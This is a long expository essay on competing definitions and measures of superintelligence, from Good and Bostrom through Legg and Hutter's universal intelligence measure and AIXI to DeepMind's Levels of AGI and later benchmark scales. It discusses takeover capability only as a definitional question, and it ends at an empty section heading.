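*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes the corresponding reply to Deutsch, arguing that what a system could do with unlimited resources does not show what it can actually do. All ordinary computers are universal in the same sense, but a pocket computer from 1985 is far less capable than a data centre.

In 1997 Bostrom put the computing power of the human brain at no more than about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and cited a lower estimate by Moravec of 10¹⁴. A person with a pencil who did one operation a second would need between three million and three billion years to simulate one second of the brain's activity. That person could in principle simulate any mind, but would not live long enough to simulate one saying a single word.

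Deutsch is aware of these limits. He told Patel that some problems would take us longer than the age of the universe, and he told Joe Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that a computer's finite memory makes no difference as long as the task doesn't exhaust it. A quality superintelligence would be of interest for the tasks that do exhaust our memory. Bostrom notes that people can keep only four or five items in mind at a time, and suggests that a machine with a larger working memory might immediately see relationships that we have to work out laboriously. But the machine would need more computation to use that memory, and a commenter in *Superintelligence 5* points out that for some ways of comparing items, the amount needed grows very fast. A mind that tried every ordering of five items would have 120 to consider, and with nine items it would have 362,880.

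Deutsch's remedy is to give people more speed and memory, which may one day be possible. But Bostrom's 1998 *FAQ* counts a human brain with extra circuitry as a possible superintelligence. People who kept up with the machines this way would themselves be superintelligent, and people without the enhancements would be as far behind as before.

Patel objected to Deutsch's claim that everyone is a universal explainer. He pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey and had trouble with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked why such people can't explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that the obstacle is almost always the ideas and culture people have acquired, and that they could learn if their circumstances changed, as his own relatives learned new languages when they had to emigrate. If Deutsch is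 right, two universal minds can still differ enormously, for their whole lives, in what they manage to understand, and so could a machine and a human.

Deutsch's argument gives some reason to hope that no thought is permanently closed to us, but quality superintelligence requires only that a machine can solve problems that people cannot solve with the brains and the years they have. On this reading, the difference between speed and quality is one of degree, though researchers can still look for it. They could give human experts an hour on a set of problems that a machine has solved, then ten hours, then a hundred, with all the notes they like. If the experts' results keep improving towards the machine's, its lead is mostly one of speed, but if they level off far below, the lead looks more like one of quality. The test would be inconclusive in the hardest cases, because nobody can give a human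 ten thousand years, and very slow improvement is hard to distinguish from none over a few months.

### Smarter than anyone, or smarter than everyone

The 1998 definition compares a superintelligence with the best individual human, but collective superintelligence has to surpass every existing organisation. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* asked why anything special should happen when a system meets its own standard, if different kinds of system have different standards and the one for organisations depends on the date. Another participant replied that Bostrom's definitions are only rough, and that he really cares about something outside humanity that could outperform the entire human race. Wal-Mart and South Korea can do more than any living person without being close to invincible.

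Later definitions set different bars. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare the machine with large groups of experts, a bar between the individual and humanity as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare it with individual humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, at least where there is room to do substantially better than humans. Prediction means working out what you will observe before you observe it, and steering means finding actions that lead to an outcome you have chosen. The clause about room for improvement explicitly states the qualification that Good's definition needed, and the two abilities replace Bostrom's list of fields. A machine could meet this definition without being a match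 for humanity, so the definition alone does not imply that everyone would die. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares have to add that such machines would think much faster than we do and could multiply and improve themselves.

Some people who share their fears therefore want a separate word. One writer on AI risk proposes "overwhelming superintelligence" for a machine so capable that humanity would have to increase its own abilities by orders of magnitude to compete. The writer proposed the term partly because people had begun to call systems superintelligent for being very good at some coding tasks, and giving the frightening idea a clumsy new name seemed easier than defending the old one. One critic saw no reason to give up the plain word so quickly, since its usual definitions already exclude such systems. Another commenter agreed that the older use was right, because Superman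 is not just slightly stronger than the strongest man, but thought that marketers were taking over the word and that a separate term was needed.

A better objection is that "overwhelming" does not describe intelligence alone. Whether a machine can overwhelm us also depends on our defences, so the same machine might be manageable if we took more care. Taking over also does not require a vast lead in intelligence, since some human conquerors were only a little cleverer than the people around them. Another participant therefore preferred "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly and leaves open how clever the machine has to be.

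The ability to copy programs makes it even harder to choose the bar. One copy of a program slightly better than the best human at nearly everything could not compete with eight billion people. Ten million well-coordinated copies might, even though each would be no smarter than before. In the debate over "overwhelming superintelligence", one contributor suggested that the most cautious comparison is between all machine intelligence combined and the part of human intelligence that people can coordinate. On that comparison, machines could pass the bar if people bought more chips or stopped cooperating.

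## Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure and its upper limit

Good and Bostrom left "far surpass" and "greatly exceeds" to the reader's judgement. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, instead gives a formula that scores every possible agent between 0 and 1. It also describes exactly which agent would score highest, although nobody can build that agent.

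### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter compared many earlier definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well it is doing, and the agent responds with an action.

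In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins in each round and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, but an intelligent player who notices that the coins are biased will change the guess. The goal in every environment is to collect as much reward as possible. Since environments give rewards for different things, this goal covers winning a game, solving a puzzle or running a company.

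How an agent works does not affect its score. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how a machine produces its answers. A table that did well across a huge range of problems would be highly intelligent by their definition.

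### Weighting by simplicity

The formula adds up an agent's expected rewards in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight, and simpler ones get more. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a very high *K*, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will print them. The score of an agent *π* is

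Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum runs over every environment *μ*, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is *π*'s expected total reward in *μ*, which is at most 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment 20 bits more complex than another counts about a millionth as much.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong on an intelligence test.

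Following Occam's razor can lead to a bad outcome. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and hands over each note if you say yes. After twelve rounds, a sensible person would say yes again, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, which is why they judge an agent by its weighted average performance across environments rather than its performance in any one of them.

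Superhuman performance at a narrow task adds almost nothing to a score on this measure. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because the basic program learns a little in almost every environment and Deep Blue only plays chess. If the shortest program describing chess were 1,000 bits long, playing it perfectly would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to a score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. The same goes for medicine, law or any other task that takes a long program to describe. A machine could therefore overtake every human expert in such fields with hardly any change in its score, Υ. Legg and Hutter did not know what a human would score, but they suggested that it might not be much more than some learning algorithms would, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

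### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in 2000. It works as follows:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and starts by giving each one a probability in proportion to 2^(−*K*).
2. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest.
3. It considers every possible course of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

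AIXI gets the highest score almost by definition, because the score is an expected reward under certain weights and AIXI always acts to maximise that expectation. It does not do best in every environment. For example, it would presumably say yes in the thirteenth round of the game with the $10 notes.

No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can work out *K* in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces something, you would have to run every shorter program and see what it produces. Some programs never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. Even if *K* were available, searching every possible future would take far too long.

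The score also can't be calculated exactly, because a computer can approach the true value but never finish the calculation. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore describe it as only "asymptotically computable" and note that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter had proposed estimating the score by generating random programs as test environments and giving the shorter ones more weight.

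Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version of AIXI that limits both the length of the programs it considers and the computing time it spends on each step (*From Grind to Grasp*, 2026). Legg and Hutter's score sets no such limits. They defend this by pointing out that we would not call a rat with human-level problem-solving more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Because the score allows any amount of resources, AIXI is a good example of a concept that is coherent but impossible to realise.

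### Two machines, two rankings

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Chess takes a long program on most computers, but a very short one on a computer with a built-in command for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore measure *K* on a fixed reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Many different machines could be used as the reference, and the choice can change how the same agents rank.

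Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. On one reference machine, X has a *K* of 2 and Y has a *K* of 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On another machine, the two complexities are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score when X is simpler | Score when Y is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

A's first score is 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.228, which is higher than B's 0.5/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.156. Swapping the complexities reverses the ranking, with B at 0.266 and A at 0.053, although both agents behave as before. Changing from metres to feet never reverses which of two lengths is greater, because it multiplies every length by the same number.

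A theorem limits how much *K* can differ between two reference machines. Each machine can run the other's programs using a translation program, so their values of *K* differ by at most the translator's length. In the example, each *K* changes by only three bits, but a realistic translator would be far longer. Each bit can double or halve a weight, so a 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes the same point about prediction, where changing the machine preserves the form of the guarantees but their constants can grow exponentially with the translator's length.

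A predictor that starts with odd weights makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then learns. An agent that starts with them may never learn, because its first action can lock it into a bad situation or keep it from finding a better one.

### Bad priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly AIXI can behave under an unlucky choice of reference machine. A prior is the set of weights an agent initially gives to possible environments. Their "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI obey almost any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow. It gives most of the weight to an environment that seems normal while the agent follows the rule but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it.

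With one setting of this prior, AIXI initially assigns about 99% probability to the hypothesis that disobeying the rule means zero reward for ever. Obeying the rule doesn't change this probability, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until the agent disobeys. AIXI therefore follows the rule as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so. If the task is to predict a series of bits and the rule gets only every third one right, AIXI keeps to the rule and predicts fewer bits correctly than it would by guessing at random.

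Their "indifference prior" applies to an agent with a limited lifespan. The reference machine scrambles each of the agent's actions with a random bit before the environment receives it, so no action has any effect on the expected reward. All agents then have the same score, so all count as optimal. Agents that run on limited resources are also vulnerable to such priors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that stops one such agent, AIXItl, from acting at all.

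Under these constructions, an agent's score can change drastically with the choice of reference machine. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. An AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum on another. It is also easy to rig the measure against a given AIXI by finding out its first action and putting nearly all the weight on an environment where that action leads to no reward and any other leads to full reward.

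Comparing agents by dominance would avoid the need to choose weights. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. At the point where two agents first act differently, there is, for either agent, an environment that gives full reward for its choice and none for the other's. AIXI therefore does not dominate an agent that does nothing.

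### Attempts to repair the measure

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. The example partly supports them, because an agent C that earned 0.95 in both X and Y would score 0.267 on either machine and beat both A and B. However, the result on dominance shows that broad competence cannot protect an agent's ranking under every choice of weights. It protects the ranking only if the machine gives little weight to environments designed to punish that agent.

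The two bad priors look unnatural, so one could try to exclude them by allowing only "natural" machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes that a class of natural machines must not allow arbitrary weights, which rules out some definitions but does not supply a satisfactory one.

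Another proposal is to require short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard. By their figures, the indifference prior needs a translator with one bit for each step of the agent's life, so the requirement would exclude it for any long-lived agent. But the dogmatic prior with the 1% threshold needs only 7 bits in one direction, and in the other little more than a description of the rule and of the standard machine. "Do nothing" is a very short rule, so a dogmatic prior that enforces it could well meet the requirement.

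People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that if everyone settles on the same reasonable one, the specific choice matters little. That argument is about prediction, where the effect of a poor starting choice fades over time. For agents, agreeing on a machine would produce a single ranking, but agreeing on a different machine could have produced a different ranking.

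Adding exploration works better, because AIXI gets stuck by never trying the alternatives. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent that explores and whose average reward approaches the best available whatever the reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. However, BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very probably disastrous. It can also meet its standard by entering an inescapable trap, since it then does as well as any agent in the trap could. Exploration also doesn't change the formula for the measure, so an exploring agent's score still depends on the reference machine.

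### The end of DeepMind's continuum

Legg and Hutter later returned to the measure in *From AGI to ASI*, a report they co-wrote at Google DeepMind. In it, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe machine intelligence as a continuum of scores that ends at AIXI, or "Universal AI". AGI lies some way along it, and ASI lies further on. They informally describe ASI as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. They argue that because the scale is continuous, they need only a significant difference in score between the two, not exact thresholds. They also say that they do not mean the score literally.

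AIXI is hard to compare with the other systems on this line because it is a method of learning and starts with no knowledge of chemistry, people or anything else. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that a fair comparison with a trained model would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might beat it on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is sure to win only once the set is broad enough. Some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but the simplest need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

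Because the measure has an upper limit, the idea of a most intelligent agent is free of contradiction once someone has chosen a reference machine. No computable agent reaches the top score, so if human brains are computable, scores above ours are always possible. This doesn't establish how far below the top we are, because Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can come as close to it as you like. A table of AIXI's first moves would do nearly as well as AIXI.

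But a well-defined upper limit on intelligence does not define where superintelligence begins, just as the speed of light does not define where "fast" begins. Unlike speeds, agents have no agreed order, because their ranking depends on the choice of reference machine. The upper limit depends on that choice too, since each machine has its own AIXI.

The measure may not even place agents along a continuum. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where the first action decides between full reward for ever and none. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, which leaves no middle range for AGI. That machine is contrived, but excluding it would require the missing definition of "natural".

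Genewein and colleagues recognise that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They also consider limiting the measure to tasks of present or future interest to humans, which would bring it much closer to what people mean by superintelligence. But they point out that a strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees for AIXI, so AIXI might no longer be the endpoint. They describe ASI in terms of human experts and human activities, and the meaning of that description doesn't depend on AIXI.

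### What intelligence adds to rational choice

The formula also assumes a particular view of rational choice, which the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Decision theory studies how to choose an action without knowing which of several possible states of the world is true. Nearly everyone agrees that the first step is to discard any action that another action dominates. After that, there are several reasonable ways to choose, and they can lead to different actions.

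Suppose one action yields 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, while another yields 4 and 3. A cautious person who compares the worst outcomes takes the second action, because 3 is better than 0. Someone who wants to minimize their largest possible regret takes the first, which falls at most 3 short of the best choice, while the second can fall 6 short. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the states and takes the first action if the first state is more than one-third likely.

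Legg and Hutter's score uses the Bayesian method, with 2^(−*K*) as the probabilities. Dominitz and Manski answer that decision theory does not rank any of these methods as more intelligent than the others. They do not count computing power as intelligence either, since a slide rule also computes but is only a device that people use. In their view, intelligence consists of drawing up a realistic list of the states that might be true, long enough to avoid unfounded certainty but short enough to reflect what we know.

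Their example is an American election poll from May 2024 with a response rate below 1.4%, in which 54.4% of those who answered supported Donald Trump. If the people who didn't answer resemble those who did, his support was about 54.4%. Without any assumption about them, it could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A justified assumption about the people who didn't answer, or a follow-up study of them, would narrow that range, but polling more people at the same response rate would not.

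Their case against the formula depends on the premise that nobody has good reason to think simpler environments more likely. Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. If there are infinitely many environments, then however they are listed, their probabilities must shrink towards zero further down the list, so some environments must count for very little. But this does not justify basing the weights on program length, let alone on program length for one particular machine.

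The rival methods, which judge agents by their worst outcome or their largest possible regret, do no better when the list contains every computable environment. Some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, so the worst outcome is the same for all agents. For any agent, there are also environments where it misses nearly all the reward another agent would have got, so the largest possible regret is practically the same for all agents. Both methods need a shorter list to be useful, which supports Dominitz and Manski's view that much of the work is in choosing the list.

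Dominitz and Manski also doubt that machine learning as now practised will lead to superintelligence. That conclusion needs two more premises, that intelligence is the ability to specify a realistic list of states and that AI on its present course will not do this better than people. They concede that "realistic" is as vague as the word it is meant to explain. Their evidence for the second premise is a review of published methods, most of which assume that missing data resemble the data at hand. The review shows what researchers have built into their tools, but it is weaker evidence about whether an AI system could find better assumptions or ask for the follow-up study. They do not rule out that some future AI will. Superintelligence remains coherent on their account, since a machine that drew up more realistic lists than any expert in almost every field would qualify.

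### A system that can change every part of itself

All these measures assume that the agent remains the same agent while it earns its rewards. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence might not. We can say that something has changed, rather than been replaced, only if some part or property of it stayed the same. For ordinary software, people track this with records kept outside the program. A system that can rewrite its goals, its description of itself and the tests by which it recognises itself has nothing inside it that must stay the same.

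Perrier expresses this algebraically with three operations. *U* updates the system, *D* labels its components so that the system can tell them apart, and *R* builds a self-description from those labels. If updating and then labelling gives the same result as labelling and then updating, the update preserves the distinctions. Perrier proves that if the order matters, the difference between the two results carries over to the self-description, except in special cases. A fixed identity requires some property that all three operations preserve. Without one, whether it counts as the same system depends on which property an observer decides to hold constant.

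Two premises connect this result to superintelligence. The first, maximal adaptivity, is that updates can change every component of the system, including its labels and self-description. The second, maximal generality, is that the system ranges over many policies, copies and self-models, so it constructs and can alter whatever unites them. Perrier says both are standard parts of the concept, but grants that existing self-modifying programs don't go that far. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, alters its policies and the framework that selects among them, but still leaves something fixed.

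Good's and Bostrom's definitions concern what a machine can do and include neither premise. Good's machine designs a better machine but need not alter itself. AIXI is a counterexample to any claim that generality requires self-modification, because it has the highest possible score for general ability and never changes the rule it follows.

Maximal adaptivity also implies less than Perrier's argument requires. A system that can change any of its components can't necessarily change all of them in a single update, just as a crew at sea can replace every plank of their ship if they do it one at a time, while standing on the others.

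The algebraic standard for a fixed identity is also very strict. For example, suppose a system has two components and an update that swaps their contents. By Perrier's definitions this is strong self-modification, and no property of the required kind survives all three operations. Yet the sum of the two components never changes, and two updates return the system to its original state. As Perrier would point out, the system's identity then depends on our choosing the sum as the criterion, but people make similar choices when they decide whether a repaired ship is the same ship.

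If the argument applies to some future system, it mainly affects predictions about that system's character, such as whether it will keep its present values or honour a commitment. It has little effect on predictions about ability, because a series of systems with nothing in common could still outperform every human at every task.

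## Definitions by performance: DeepMind's levels and later scales

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines ASI without a formula, by ranking machines according to how many people they outperform. It calls this scheme "Levels of AGI" and puts ASI at the top. Shane Legg was one of its eight authors, all of whom worked at Google DeepMind. Later scales set a higher or more exact standard, but all of them depend on a list of tasks that somebody has to draw up.

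### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI before proposing their own. They judge a system by what it can do rather than by its inner workings, and they count what it achieves in tests even if no one has put it to use. They also separate performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from breadth, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. Their table therefore has one column for narrow systems and one for general ones, and its examples date from September 2023.

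| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | crowds of online workers |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
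| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (this would be ASI) |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question. Otherwise a machine that could write one correct sentence of Icelandic would count as a virtuoso, since well over 99% of people know no Icelandic. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT could write short essays at Level 2, but it was at Level 1 for mathematics and most other tasks, and so at Level 1 overall.

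A general machine would reach Level 5, and count as an ASI, if it were even slightly better than the best human at each task, whereas Good and Bostrom both require a large lead. Level 5 is still demanding, because the best human differs from task to task. Nobody is the world's best at both chess and chemistry, so a machine that was narrowly the best at everything would be far more capable overall than any one person.

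Morris and colleagues put the calculator at Level 0 in their table, although its results alone would place it beside the chess program Stockfish. They put it there because they do not count it as AI, which is a judgement about how it works.

Two columns are also too few to describe breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports their objection that the 2023 scheme makes every system either narrow or general. Suppose a machine outdid everyone at mathematics, law and programming but at nothing else. Its closest fit in the 2023 table would be the narrow column, alongside a program that only plays chess, whereas a five-level scale can distinguish the two.

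### From the best person to the best organisation

In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues keep AGI at Level 2 but set a higher standard for ASI, which has to outperform large groups of human experts, not just individuals, on "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity". They require it to outperform both because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it would be hard to say whether to compare them with a person or with an organisation.

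A machine can be an ASI on the 2023 scale but not by the 2026 definition. Suppose a machine does as much work in a year as 20 of the best specialists in every field. It beats every individual at everything, so it is an ASI on the 2023 scale. Suppose also that a laboratory has 1,000 people, each half as productive as the best specialist. Even if four-fifths of their effort is lost to meetings and duplicated work, they do as much as 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100 of the best specialists. This is five times the machine's output, so the machine is not an ASI by the 2026 definition.

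But the laboratory could lose its lead if the machine's owners ran more copies. If they ran 20 and lost half of the copies' effort to coordination, the copies would do the work of 20 × 20 × 0.5 = 200 specialists, twice as much as the laboratory. So the higher bar specifies which humans to compare the machine with, but not how many copies count as one machine.

Genewein and colleagues define the human side of the comparison more carefully. They mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from all of humanity could do, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. If a committee would write a worse novel than its best novelist, for example, the novelist's work sets the standard. They also fix the technology available to the group so that the standard doesn't rise as tools improve, since people could otherwise meet any standard by building an ASI and asking it for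 the answer. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would have to do reliably better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, that means outdoing 200,000 years of expert work in about a year.

They considered a still higher bar, "human obsolescence", which a machine would meet if adding a large group of humans to it made virtually no difference to the results. They rejected this bar partly because people might overlook that an ASI would still need humans to direct it towards results humans find useful. They also grant that a machine at expert level in a broad range of fields, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. That is reasonable, since no human is an expert in more than a few fields, but it means that even by their own account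 "superintelligence" begins below their bar for ASI.

### Six advantages and four routes

Genewein and colleagues expect machines to pass human level because digital systems have six advantages over brains:

- They can take in and produce information very fast. Current models can read several books in seconds.
- More computing power lets them think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
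- They can hold far more in working memory and memorise far more text.
- They can move to a better computer, even while running.
- People can copy them complete with everything they have learned, and can pause, restore or multiply the copies as needed.
- Copies can share their experience directly, including the raw adjustments that learning makes to them.

All six advantages grow with computing power, while a brain benefits much less from it. Most of them concern speed, memory and number, so they support Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence more directly than his quality form. Fast communication may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate only slowly. A machine that exchanges data quickly might never need such abstractions and so might not learn to form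 them.

They describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which developers could follow at the same time. The first is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data, though good human-written text may run out this decade. The second is to discover a fundamentally different kind of algorithm, but such a discovery is nearly impossible to forecast. The third is for many AGIs to form companies or markets that are superintelligent as a whole. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, which could bring explosive growth or soon level off, and there is no historical precedent for predicting which.

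The third route could produce an ASI without any single machine being cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues think it might work even if individual machines stop improving near the human level. That might happen because of an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. But a research field does form new concepts over ten years. If machines could not, even a large group of them would do worse than the human experts on every problem that needed a new concept, and would fail the test for ASI if there were many such problems.

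### A superintelligence test with numbers

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) replaces "better" with a calculation in its definition of superintelligence. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use, and Chojecki similarly ranks AI systems from AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-4 (full AGI) and AAI-5 (superintelligence). To reach AAI-5, a system must pass six tests, or "gates".

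The first gate compares the system with teams of human experts, who do the same tasks under the same limits on cost. The tasks come in groups called families, and in each family the system's margin is

*m* = *L* / (*s* / √*n*).

Here *L* is the system's average lead over the experts, *s* is the standard deviation of that lead across tasks, and *n* is the number of tasks in the family. The suggested threshold is *m* ≥ 2, roughly the usual 95% standard for ruling out luck.

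Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the lead has a spread *s* of 12 points. With 36 tasks, *s*/√*n* is 12/6 = 2, so a lead of 4 points gives a margin of 2 and the system passes. With 3,600 tasks, *s*/√*n* is 12/60 = 0.2, so a lead of only 0.4 points gives the same margin.

| Tasks in the family | Lead needed to pass (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 (the minimum allowed) | 10.7 |
| 36 | 4 |
| 576 | 1 |
| 3,600 | 0.4 |

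Testing on more tasks makes us more certain that the system has some lead, but does not make the lead larger. If the leads follow a bell curve, a system that is 4 points ahead on average does better than the experts on about 63% of tasks, and one that is 0.4 points ahead does better on about 51%. Few people would call the second system superintelligent, but it passes the gate. Dividing the lead by the spread alone would give 0.33 for the first system and 0.03 for the second, however many tasks there were. A definition could require a minimum value of that ratio as well as a margin of 2.

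The coverage rule sets how many families the system has to win. Chojecki requires it to pass in at least 95% of them, but also requires a margin of at least 2 in every family. Chojecki notes that the second condition makes the first redundant and keeps the 95% only as a reminder. Suppose there are 20 families and a system's true lead in each is large enough for an expected margin of 3. Because of chance variation, it would pass in any one family about 84% of the time. If the results are independent, it would pass in at least 19 families, enough to meet the 95% rule, about 15% of the time, but in all 20 only about 3% of the time. The gate can therefore reject a system with a solid lead because of one unlucky result. It can also accept a system with a tiny lead if the families are large enough.

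Scores also have a maximum, so if the experts get full marks throughout a family, no system can outscore them there and none can reach AAI-5. The solution is to leave out such cases, as with noughts and crosses in Good's definition.

The other five gates cover the system's pace of self-improvement, its coordination and accuracy, its output per dollar, its rate of innovation, and its overall score. The last does involve size, because after reaching AAI-4 the system must make two further leaps in its overall score. With one of the suggested settings, each leap divides the distance from a perfect score by about 2.7, so a score of 0.90 would have to rise to about 0.986 over the two leaps. But this compares the system with its own past, not with people. The overall score combines ratings that stop at 1, and Chojecki suggests that 1 could stand for the performance of an expert team. A system far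 better than the team would then get the same rating as one that only matched it.

Chojecki also offers a proof that a system at AAI-3 will reach AAI-5 with finite resources, given certain assumptions. One is that the system's margin over the experts keeps growing by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources until it passes the threshold, which nearly assumes the conclusion. Another cannot hold as written, because it implies that the overall score rises ever faster for as long as the system keeps using resources, but the score cannot exceed 1. The proof doesn't show that the system would pass all six gates before this growth had to stop.

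### Who picks the tasks

A machine's rating on any of these scales depends on the tasks used to test it. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include, what share a system has to pass and whether some should be compulsory. They propose no benchmark, because they think choosing one is very complex and should involve many organisations and disciplines. They do say the tasks should be ones people value in real life, for artistic or social reasons as well as economic ones. They also want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. That makes it harder for developers to train a system for the test, but a machine rated as an ASI could lose that rating when testers add something it can't do.

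One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to start from psychology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines with people rigorously, and it proposes a list of cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. A list of human abilities suits AGI well but ASI less well, because it leaves out whatever a machine can do that humans can't.

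*ASI-Bench* (2026) tests research ability instead. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours building its 60 projects, which span 11 scientific fields. The test gradually withdraws guidance on methods to see how far an AI system can get alone. Independent research is a large part of what people expect from ASI, but a machine could get full marks on this test and still be poor at negotiating or writing novels. Completing projects that experts designed is also much easier than outperforming a whole research field.

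The limits on resources matter as much as the tasks. If an expert costs $100 an hour, a cap of $1,000 per task buys ten hours of one expert's time, which is too little to represent a team's effort. A machine might beat the humans under that cap and lose to them under a cap of $1 million. Morris and colleagues also ask whether the humans should have tools. In their example, it would be more useful to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none.

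"Virtually all" allows exceptions but does not specify them. If the list has 10,000 tasks and a machine may fail 1% of them, it may fail 100. That hardly matters if the tasks are minor, but they could include designing AI systems, judging whether a source is lying and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also do some tasks badly and still count as generally intelligent. They argue that once a machine has passed enough varied tests, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised to matter. That is a fair answer about undiscovered failures, but it does not address known failures at important tasks. To rule those out, a definition needs a list of compulsory tasks, and the only candidates they mention are abilities such as learning new skills.

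Physical work is another possible exception. The 2023 levels do not require it. Genewein and colleagues define ASI in terms of all "human activity", which taken literally includes nursing and plumbing. A machine with no robot body would then fail to qualify, however well it could reason. The Kardashev-style scale lets software-only systems skip the test of physical skill.

### Scoring work that nobody can do or check

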